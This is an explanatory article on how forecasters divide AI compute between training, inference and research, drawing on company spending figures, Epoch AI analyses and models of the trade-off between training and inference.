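# How forecasters divide future AI compute between training, inference and AI research

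## What is being divided, and in what units

AI compute is the calculation that AI chips do. Companies use it to train AI models, run finished models for customers and do the research that leads to the next models. A forecast of AI compute usually starts with a total, such as the number of chips the industry will have in some future year. The same chips can train one very large model, serve a billion users or run a large workforce of AI systems that do research, but chips doing one of these jobs are not available for the others. Allocation forecasts estimate how the total will be divided among these uses.

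The usual unit for a stock of chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a mixed collection of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these stocks, estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. It notes that 1 million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous GPT-4-scale training runs. OpenAI also had around a billion users to serve.

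Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a rough calculation from 2025, describes a third use of the same chips. It starts from the roughly 480,000 H100e that OpenAI then had for running models. It combines this capacity with usage figures to estimate an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word), then divides by the number of tokens that would match one person's working day. The result is 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that the models could already do. If OpenAI had put all these workers on AI research, it would have had no chips left for its customers.

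### The uses

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, divides a leading company's compute into training runs, synthetic data generation, research experiments, research automation, external deployment and monitoring.

A training run has two stages. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as the model processes a fixed body of data. Post-training then makes the model useful, partly with further examples and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. The final training run is the one that produces a released model, and it includes both stages. Synthetic data generation is the use of one model to write training text for another. Much of that text is discarded. Dean guesses that GPT-4o processed about 16 tokens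 for every one kept after search and grading.

Experiments are test runs that show which methods work. Research automation means running AI systems, such as coding agents, that do AI research inside the company. It is growing quickly from a small base. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents is doubling roughly every month, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The two categories are easy to confuse because an automated researcher spends much of its time launching experiments. Dean counts the compute used to run the agent as research automation and the compute used by the test runs it starts as experiment compute.

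External inference means running models for customers. Dean lists monitoring separately, by which he means using smaller models to check the inputs and outputs of larger ones. Development compute, called R&D compute in company accounts, is all the compute a company does not use to serve customers.

Some chips do no work because they are still waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A company may also hold chips in reserve for peaks in demand or for a run that has not begun. Chips also sit idle in the middle of jobs. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that in one reinforcement learning workload, chips spent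 about half their total time waiting for the slowest machine to finish.

Dean's categories add up to 100% without a row for idle chips because he applies an average utilisation of 30% to the whole. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. This is reasonable, but a forecaster who adds a row for idle chips and also applies Dean's 30% has probably subtracted some idle chips twice.

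### Two boundary cases

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. At each step, the model writes a batch of attempted solutions, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the training process then updates the model's parameters. Writing a rollout is technically inference, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers use the same software for it as for deployed models. They have to keep generating new rollouts because each update changes the model and makes the old ones stale.

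Generating responses takes up most of the time in each training step. *RollPacker* (2025) timed a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding and tasks graded by another model. Generation took about 70% of each step, scoring 5–13% and parameter updates 21–23%. *ROSE* (2026) reports over 70% for rollouts on tasks where the model acts in a simulated environment. These are research set-ups with fairly small models, and the survey found a lower share where responses were short, so the figure for a frontier company could be quite different.

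A forecaster who sorts by type of calculation would therefore count most of this time as inference, while one who sorts by purpose would count all of it as training. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI automation, gives a good reason to sort by purpose. Training is a fixed cost because it produces parameters that a company can copy any number of times without paying for them again, while inference is a cost that recurs with every use. Rollouts belong to training by that test. The distinction is not sharp, as *GATE* acknowledges, because companies deploy intermediate versions while training continues and keep updating models after release. Where the work happens is not much help either, because *ROSE* runs rollouts on chips that also serve users.

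Regulators have also had to decide what counts as training compute. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of the amount of calculation). If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not public, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the compute used to generate it. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. Dean does not count synthetic data as training. Doing so would raise the training share in his 2024 estimate from 40% to 60%, without any change in what the chips did.

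The second boundary case is a model that is trained but never released, such as a large model that a company trains for three months and shelves because the result is disappointing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, group such a run with experiments and the rest of R&D. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also reserve "training" for publicly released models and count everything else under other uses. Dean's training row includes attempts at a next-generation model whether or not a release follows. Kumar and Manning took their baseline split from an analysis by Dean, so they appear to have applied a share based on a broader definition of training to a narrower one.

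The European Commission counts a shelved model's training compute towards a released model's total if the released model starts from the shelved model's parameters. If the shelved model is only a "parent" whose outputs train the released model, the compute used to train the parent does not count, but the compute used to generate private training data does. If the developer reuses only what its staff learned, none of the shelved model's compute counts.

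Timing makes the category even harder to measure, because a company pays for a training run months before outsiders can see whether a release follows. Denain and Wu therefore match each period's spending to the models released one quarter later. Outsiders also do not know how OpenAI separates "training" from "research" in its figures for 2024, so Epoch AI added the two together as R&D.

### Three totals

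A share means little until one knows what it is a share of, and the literature uses three different totals.

The largest total that forecasters divide is the world's AI compute, which includes much that is unrelated to frontier language models, such as the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. The next largest is a single company's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Its reading of the reported figures suggests that about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to R&D. If that share also held at the end of the year, OpenAI's R&D used about 5–7.5% of the world's operating AI compute.

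It is also hard to decide which chips belong in a company's total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so counting chips by owner would leave out most of their compute. Google owns an enormous fleet, but Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of it. The estimate for OpenAI leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might add about 25% to the total, all of it inference, which would turn an even split between R&D and inference into 40% R&D and 60% inference.

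The third total is training compute alone, summed over all the models trained in a year. Kumar and Manning use it to define the "largest model share", the fraction of the year's training compute that went into the biggest run. In 2020, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the training compute for the released models in Epoch AI's database. This figure does not measure how much of its own compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.

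The dates used also affect the split, because capacity is measured at a point in time while FLOP accumulate over a period. Dean estimates that OpenAI rented an average of 250,000 H100s over 2024 but had 460,000 by the end of the year. Dividing the compute used for training in 2024 by a full year of capacity at the December level would make the training share look far too small.

### Dollars, chip-hours and FLOP

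Forecasters measure shares in money, in chip time or in calculation done, and these give different answers. The formula that connects them, in the European Commission's notation, is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the calculation done in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip in FLOP per second and U the utilisation. One of the Commission's own examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

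As an example, an imaginary company rents 10 million chip-hours of H100s, each with a peak speed rounded to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The utilisation figures below are Dean's. The prices are the two ends of the range that Denain and Wu assume, with the higher price used for training on the assumption that the company pays more for closely connected chips.

| Use | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Utilisation | Cost | FLOP |
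|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4 million (40%) | $3.00 | 35% | $12 million (50%) | 5.0 × 10²⁴ (64%) |
| Post-training | 2 million (20%) | $3.00 | 20% | $6 million (25%) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ (18%) |
| External inference | 4 million (40%) | $1.50 | 10% | $6 million (25%) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ (18%) |

External inference accounts for 40% of the chip-hours, 25% of the money and 18% of the FLOP. If the company paid the same price for every chip-hour, the shares of money and chip-hours would be equal, but the share of FLOP would still be 18%. Denain and Wu warn that their own results are shares of spending, which may differ from shares of FLOP. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training.

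The rollouts of reinforcement learning show how far the measures can diverge. Training a model on one token takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter, by the Commission's approximation, and generating one takes roughly 2, by the rule that Epoch AI uses. If the model trains once on every token it writes, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 FLOP, a quarter of the calculation. In the *RollPacker* timings it took about 70% of the clock. (Discarded attempts would push the quarter up.)

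Utilisation is also the least certain number in the formula. Epoch AI's assumptions for inference range from 5% to 30%. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give 5–20% in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix, so their lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of twenty. Any conversion from dollars to FLOP is subject to this uncertainty.

Numerical precision is a smaller complication. Denain and Wu put the same chip at 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.51 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit, so a developer who switches to 8-bit can report about 50% more FLOP from the same hardware. H100e is based on peak arithmetic speed, which makes it less suitable for text generation, where speed tends to be limited by memory bandwidth. Dean uses H100e for most purposes but switches to memory bandwidth when he calculates how many AI researchers a company could run.

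### Forecasts, scenarios and grids

Forecasters also differ in how they express uncertainty about a share. A point forecast gives one value, such as a training share of 40% in a certain year. A probability distribution gives a range of values and how likely they are, often summarized as a median and a 90% interval. Kumar and Manning publish their model counts this way. They draw the largest model share at random from a range, but their baseline fixes the split between training and other uses, so its intervals do not include uncertainty about that split.

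A scenario is a set of assumptions that together produce one path, and it has no probability unless its author assigns one. Dean's division of compute is part of a scenario, and he labels it "a best guess not an informed forecast". A scenario grid is a table that combines every scenario on one axis with every scenario on the other. Three scenarios for chip supply and three for allocation give nine cells, and the spread across them is not a 90% interval or any other statement of probability.

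## How today's division is estimated

Published figures for the share of compute that went to training in 2024 range from about 7% to 90%. The 7% is the share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to the final training runs of models it released. Dean estimates that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training. Counting all of OpenAI's development compute as training gives about 71%. The 90% comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* model, as cited by Kumar and Manning.

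The 7% and the 71% come from the same estimate of OpenAI's spending and differ only because they use different definitions. Dean's 40% and *GATE*'s 90% come from other methods, and definitions explain only part of the gaps.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's total compute spending on reports in The Information and The New York Times, which drew on documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists saw. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years of accounts, so OpenAI must have paid more than $1 billion for research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumes two years, which gives $2 billion. Adding training brings development to $5 billion, and adding inference brings the total to just under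 $7 billion. Development's share is 74%, or 71% with inference rounded up to $2 billion.

The two-year schedule is a guess, but the result does not depend on it much. A three-year schedule would raise the development share to 77%, and counting only the $1 billion in the accounts would lower it to 69%.

A bigger problem is that the documents date from September, so their figures for the last quarter of 2024 are projections. Epoch AI checked them against other evidence. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and made heavy losses, which fits compute spending of around $6 billion. Inference spending of $1.8 billion also implies a plausible gross margin of about 50%. These checks would probably reveal a badly wrong total, but they would not reveal an error in how OpenAI divided the rest of the spending between training and research.

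The 2024 figures presumably also exclude Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI thinks may have cost less than OpenAI's own inference. If it had cost the same, including it would lower the development share to 58%.

### Costing the final runs

Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs separately to get from 71% to 7%. It looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the video generator Sora Turbo and a preview of the reasoning model o3.

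For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the price of a chip-hour. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, and that an H100 cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. The geometric means of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million, the low ends $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion. Epoch AI puts the cost of all of OpenAI's final runs in the period at about $500 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the 7%, which therefore depends heavily on the estimated number of chips in one cluster.

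For the other models, Epoch AI started from FLOP. Its range for GPT-4o is 1–5 × 10²⁵, and for Sora Turbo it is 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, a factor of a hundred. Denain and Wu rearrange the formula that connects chips and FLOP so that it gives a cost in dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Dividing a run's FLOP count by the FLOP one chip actually performs in an hour gives the number of chip-hours. For two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and for fine-tuning on examples, and a price of $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour. They chose a lower utilisation than Epoch AI's usual default because the H800, the chip in their calculation, has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. With these ranges, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million, even if the FLOP count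 is exact.

Denain and Wu carry this uncertainty into the final estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from assumed distributions. Utilisation and price each follow a log-normal distribution, which is skewed and has only positive values, with the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Each draw uses one price and one utilisation for all models, because they think these depend more on the market and the period than on the individual model. This makes the final interval wider, because if each model had its own random price, an overestimate for one would tend to cancel an underestimate for another.

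The article gives two conflicting utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the body and 1–10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix range is about a third of the middle of the body range, so using it makes reinforcement learning about three times as expensive. For a model that did a tenth of its FLOP in reinforcement learning, this would raise the cost of the whole run by more than 40%. The published results probably use the appendix range, because the appendix describes the simulation, but the article does not confirm this.

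### Reconciling the 40% and the 90%

Dean and Epoch AI agree fairly well on how much compute went to customers. Dean's rows for training, synthetic data, experiments and research automation add up to 65%, not far from Epoch AI's 71%. Some of the difference may arise because Dean divides chips while Epoch AI divides dollars. Dean also checked his estimate for customers against usage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean adjusts this for growth during the year and for users' input, and gets an average of about 2 trillion tokens a day. He calculates that 75,000 H100s could handle this, or 30% of the 250,000 that OpenAI was renting on average.

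Dean and Epoch AI disagree about how compute was divided within development. Dean estimates that 40% of all compute went to training runs and 4% to experiments. Epoch AI's figures leave about 64% of spending for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and everything else besides final training runs.

Part of the difference comes from how training is defined, because Dean's 40% share for training includes attempts that OpenAI never released. The runs he describes account for only 22%. They are a pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on an average of 100,000 H100s for two and a half months, which total 650,000 H100-months. He estimates that OpenAI rented 3 million H100-months over the year. The other 18 points could be abandoned attempts that he does not list, or he may have set the share too high.

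The gap between 7% and 22% looks more like a disagreement about facts. The pre-training run that Dean describes is probably GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released, so Epoch AI would also count it as a final run. Dean's cluster size for this run is at the top of Epoch AI's range. The two estimates differ much more on reinforcement learning. At Dean's average utilisation of 30%, the chips he assigns to reinforcement learning would do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's high estimate for the additional training behind OpenAI's reasoning models is 30% of the base model's compute, which is at most 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model built on GPT-4o. Some of the reinforcement learning that Dean counts may have gone into models released after Epoch AI's cut-off, but it would have to be most of it to explain the difference.

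Broadening the definition of training cannot raise OpenAI's share to 90%, because the 71% already includes everything except inference. To reach 90% with $5 billion of development spending, OpenAI would have had to spend about $560 million on inference instead of $1.8 billion. Measuring in FLOP rather than dollars might explain some of the gap. If development work ran at three times the utilisation of inference, 71% of the dollars would be about 88% of the FLOP, though adding Microsoft's inference would lower the share. *GATE* also calculates its 90% share within a model of the whole economy, so the figure is not evidence of what any company did in 2024 and is unsuitable for averaging with the other estimates as a starting point for forecasts.

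### Final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai

One company's figures for one year are weak evidence for a general claim. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs and compare it with that spending.

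| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | Q3 2024 – Q2 2025 |
| Releases counted | Q2 2024 – Q1 2025 | Q1 – Q4 2025 | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share of final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

Final runs were a minority of development spending at all three companies, although OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times larger than either of the others. This is the most solid finding in the literature, and it would hold even if the estimates contained fairly large errors. MiniMax's final runs, for example, would have to cost more than twice the median estimate to reach half of its development spending.

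The final runs' shares could be considerably higher if measured in FLOP instead of dollars. If OpenAI's other development work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the dollars but about 17.5% of the FLOP. Under the same assumption, MiniMax's share would rise from 22.6% to 37%.

The totals for the two Chinese companies also have problems. Z.ai's $216 million covers only fees paid to outside compute providers. The company also owns and leases some equipment, so its true total is higher and the share of final runs is somewhat lower than 12.3%. For MiniMax, Epoch AI elsewhere gives R&D compute of $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million that Denain and Wu use for those quarters plus the one before. Unless the two figures come from different lines of the accounts, the four-quarter total is too low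 and the 22.6% share is too high.

### Do followers spend more of their budget on final runs?

Denain and Wu use the three companies to test whether followers need fewer experiments than companies at the frontier, and so can put a larger share of their budget into final runs. A frontier company has to try many research directions to find out which ones work at scale. A follower can read publications, hear rumours, study how the leading models behave or train on their outputs. If followers do need fewer experiments, they can reproduce a frontier model for much less than it cost to develop.

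MiniMax seems to fit. Its share is more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, even though Z.ai was also behind the frontier.

MiniMax's result also depends on a single model family. Denain and Wu estimate that the video generator Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, and the difference from Z.ai disappears. The 12.2% is a lower bound, because they removed Hailuo from the final runs but could not remove its experiments from the total. OpenAI's figure is no more certain, because the estimate for GPT-4.5 alone ranges from about 3% to 24% of its development spending.

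Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right. It is plausible that followers spend a larger share on final runs, but these data cannot distinguish a company that copies from one that happened to train an expensive video model. They therefore don't justify assuming a larger share for followers in a forecast.

### Company splits in 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence separates development from serving customers but does not separate out final training runs. The table gives the main splits, with each percentage a share of the two columns' total. "Filed" means the underlying figures come from a document the company submitted for a share offering.

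| Company and period | Development | External inference | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Leaked, partly projected; research cost inferred |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | Inferred from reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Leaked projections; inference inferred from margin |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 49% | Filed totals; split inferred |
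| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% | Filed totals; split inferred |
| MiniMax, Q1 – Q3 2025 | $142 million (79%) | $38 million (21%) | Filed |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million (95%) | $9 million (5%) | Filed |

Epoch AI inferred the even split at OpenAI in 2025 from press reports. OpenAI's audited accounts for that year have since leaked. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron published the accounts and the Financial Times verified them, but OpenAI has not filed them publicly. The accounts show costs of $34 billion and revenue of about $13 billion. Stan (2026) reports the same figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

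OpenAI's audited accounts do not show how its compute was divided. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社, in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), puts R&D at about $19 billion and sales, marketing and other expenses at nearly $6 billion. That leaves around $9 billion of the $34 billion total, presumably the cost of serving customers. The R&D figure also includes researchers' pay, so it does not follow that two thirds of OpenAI's compute went to development.

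The even split can still be checked roughly. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for compute in 2026 as roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. An even split would put a little over $8 billion of that into inference, which fits within the $9 billion. The even split is therefore consistent with the audited figures, though a split of 55 to 45 in either direction would be about as consistent.

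The best evidence on any frontier company is Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it publicly on 26 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The S-1 lists compute and infrastructure costs of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Half-year figures are normally unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, still says that the information may change.

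Anthropic treats its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads and does not disclose how it decides to divide it. The split comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's cost of revenue, mainly from running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. That is at most 27% of its compute, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude cost up to another $640 million, which the table adds to external inference because free users are also outside the company. At least $5.93 billion remains for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

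The leaked figures for Anthropic in 2025 fit this fairly well. Epoch AI used projections that The Information reported in December 2025. It counted the $4.1 billion of training costs as development, and calculated inference costs from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. The total of $6.8 billion is consistent with the $4.381 billion that Anthropic later reported for the first nine months of that year, if its spending rose moderately in the last quarter. The resulting development share of 60% for the whole year also falls between the minimum shares for the two half-years.

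The development share seems to have fallen at OpenAI, from over 70% in 2024 to about half in 2025, and risen at Anthropic, from perhaps half in early 2025 to about two thirds in early 2026. The periods differ, and the companies' accounts may treat inference on cloud platforms differently. Still, a forecast that extended OpenAI's shift towards inference to the whole industry would have been wrong about Anthropic.

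Anthropic's inference share was smaller, at 27%, partly because it chose not to move chips from research to serving customers. It states that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could have served more of them by doing so. Its revenue grew fourteenfold between the two half-years, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3 times. Efficiency and pricing explain some of that difference.

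The remaining two thirds includes staff use of Claude, for research and other work, as well as training and experiments. The filing does not separate these uses. Staff use could be substantial. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

Anthropic's compute split may have changed again in the third quarter of 2026. The research firm Sacra reports compute and infrastructure costs of $9.863 billion for the quarter, more than for the whole first half of the year. About $5 billion of this was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic described as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year agreements, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. If all of that capacity served customers, external inference took at least half of the quarter's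 spending. If Anthropic spread it across all workloads, external inference's share may have barely changed. The higher price also means that the quarter's spending overstates how much capacity Anthropic added.

Rentals between AI companies also make compute harder to attribute. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the S-1 of SpaceX, whose AI division develops the Grok models. In it, the company describes training Grok 5 on its Colossus II cluster while renting out capacity there and at the original Colossus. The passage does not divide SpaceX's own use between training and inference. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for some of the rented capacity, and Tom's Hardware puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity. A forecaster who assigns all of Colossus to Grok, and then estimates Anthropic's compute from its spending, counts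 the rented chips twice.

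## Deriving the training and inference shares from cost

Company accounts show no common trend to extend, but a forecaster can start from cost instead. A company can often get equally good answers by spending more on training and less on inference, or the reverse. If companies aim for the cheapest combination, their split depends mainly on how easily training and inference can replace each other.

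### How one replaces the other

The simplest method is to train a smaller model for longer. Training compute is proportional to both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, while the compute needed to generate a token depends only on the parameters. More data can make up for fewer parameters, which reduces the compute needed for every answer. The usual reference point is the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, under which about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. Companies often use far more tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter.

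Distillation and pruning also use more training compute to reduce inference compute. In distillation, a company trains a large model, then uses its outputs to fine-tune a smaller one. Pruning removes the parameters that matter least and trains the rest again, usually over several rounds. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) calculate that shrinking a model to a tenth of its size by removing 20% of the remaining parameters in each round takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

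Other methods reduce training compute by using more inference compute. A company can run the same model many times on one problem and keep the best answer, which works well when answers are easy to check, as when a program can be tested. It can also let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls the first method parallel scaling and the second sequential scaling. Tree search, which comes from game-playing programs, combines the two by exploring many possible continuations. The chess computer Deep Blue relied almost entirely on search and evaluated over 100 million positions a second. AlphaGo evaluated far fewer positions in the harder game of Go, because its trained networks picked out the promising moves.

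Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far each method can go before performance suffers. The table gives their ranges in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The last column gives the exchange rate m, which is the inference figure divided by the training figure. It is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

| Method | Training compute | Inference compute | Average m |
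|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, longer training | 1.2 more | 0.7 less | 0.6 |
| Pruning | about 1 more | about 1 less | about 1 |
| Tree search | 1.6 less | 1.6 more | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 less | 1.45 more | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 less | 6 more | 2 |

In the top row, a company uses 16 times the compute to train a model a fifth of the size, which takes about 80 times as much data. The evidence behind the other rows is narrow. The pruning data come from image models and the search data from the board game Hex. The figures for answers that are easy to check extrapolate well beyond the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in them. They expect combinations of methods to save two or three orders of magnitude at most, because many methods work in the same way. For example, longer training and pruning both reduce the number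 of parameters, so a company that has done one will gain less from the other.

These estimates predate reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord found from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Four orders of magnitude of training therefore match two of inference, which gives an m of 0.5, but this covers only the reinforcement learning part of training.

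Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the returns to reinforcement learning might be higher than Ord's core estimate. That estimate comes from two panels of one OpenAI chart, which show a single model's scores on a mathematics competition. The reply also points out that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. If so, some of the inference savings at "constant performance" come from a loss of quality that the benchmarks don't detect.

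Roberts and colleagues provide the newest measurements, though not on reasoning models. They fitted scaling laws to 106 small models and gave each model the same inference budget per token, so smaller models got more attempts at each question. In their main comparison, the budget allowed about 27 attempts for a model with 37 million parameters and one for a model with 901 million. On a set of simple reasoning questions, the smaller model, trained for much longer, produced at least one correct answer 57.9% of the time. The best model trained by the Chinchilla rule, with 901 million parameters and the same training compute, did so 18.4% of the time. Small models kept their advantage after fine-tuning, although the best amount of extra training fell somewhat.

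This is good evidence that a developer who plans to sample repeatedly should train a smaller model for longer. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, since all 106 models had fewer than a billion parameters. Counting a question as solved if any attempt is correct also assumes that someone can recognise the correct one. Roberts and colleagues fixed the training and inference budgets separately, so their result does not show how much a company should spend on each.

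### The cheapest split

Ege Erdil derived that split in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the inference compute it needs by 90%. It can then deliver the same service with 10 units of each, which reduces the total from 101 to 20. Another tenfold increase in training, to 100 units, would reduce inference to 1 unit and bring the total back to 101. The product of the two amounts is always 100, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal.

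The same reasoning works for other exchange rates. Let T be training compute and I inference compute over the life of the model. Multiplying T by any factor x allows the company to divide I by xᵐ, so I × Tᵐ stays constant. Raising training by 1% costs 1% of T and saves about m% of I. It is worth doing as long as mI is larger than T, and the total is smallest when

T = m × I

The cheapest ratio of training to inference is therefore m to 1, which makes training's share of the total m/(m + 1). With m = 1, the share is half. The averages in the table above range from 0.6 to 2, giving shares from 37% to 67%. This result only requires the exchange rate to hold for small changes around the company's actual choice, not over several orders of magnitude.

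Erdil's example for m = 2 starts with 300 units divided equally. Increasing training from 150 to about 189 reduces the inference needed from 150 to about 95. The ratio is then almost exactly 2 to 1, and the total falls to 283, a saving of less than 6%. With m = 1, a company that puts three quarters of its compute into one use spends only 15% more than it needs to, while a split of 10 to 1 costs 74% more. Cost is therefore a strong reason to avoid very lopsided splits, but it helps little in choosing between, say, 50% and 65%. Erdil concludes only that neither use should exceed the other by a factor of ten or more, because that would require m to be below 0.1 or above 10.

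Erdil was partly explaining why training a large model took about as much compute as a year of inference. Sam Altman's figure of 100 billion words a day, which Erdil reads as tokens, comes to about 36 trillion a year. A large model at the time trained on around 10 trillion tokens, each of which took about three times as much compute as a token at inference, so training was equivalent to about 30 trillion tokens of inference. This comparison assumes a single model size and covers only one training run. In the estimates for OpenAI's spending in 2024, final runs cost a little over a quarter as much as inference, but all development cost nearly three times as much. By Erdil's rule, the company therefore trained too little if T includes only final runs, but too much if it includes all development. Experiments arguably belong in T, since better methods also reduce the inference needed for a given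 result.

The expected number of users also matters, because I is the total for all of them. Villalobos and Atkinson imagine 300 million people who each send one query of 1,000 tokens a day to a model the size of GPT-3. Over a year, inference would cost about ten times as much as training the model by the Chinchilla rule. With m = 1, its developer could replace 1 unit of training and 10 of inference with 3.2 of each, reducing the total from 11 to 6.3. A laboratory that wants to run a model only a few times would do better to train less and spend more on each run.

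If Ord's figure of 0.5 for m in reinforcement learning is right, a company should expand this training until it uses half as much compute as inference. This can justify enormous increases from a low base. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 unit of compute and inference takes a million. Increasing reinforcement learning 10,000-fold would cut inference 100-fold, so each would take 10,000 units and the total would fall to 20,000. Another 10,000-fold increase would take 100 million units and save fewer than 10,000. Ord attributes the rapid gains from reinforcement learning to its low starting point. He expects most further progress from this kind of training to require longer reasoning, and so higher inference costs.

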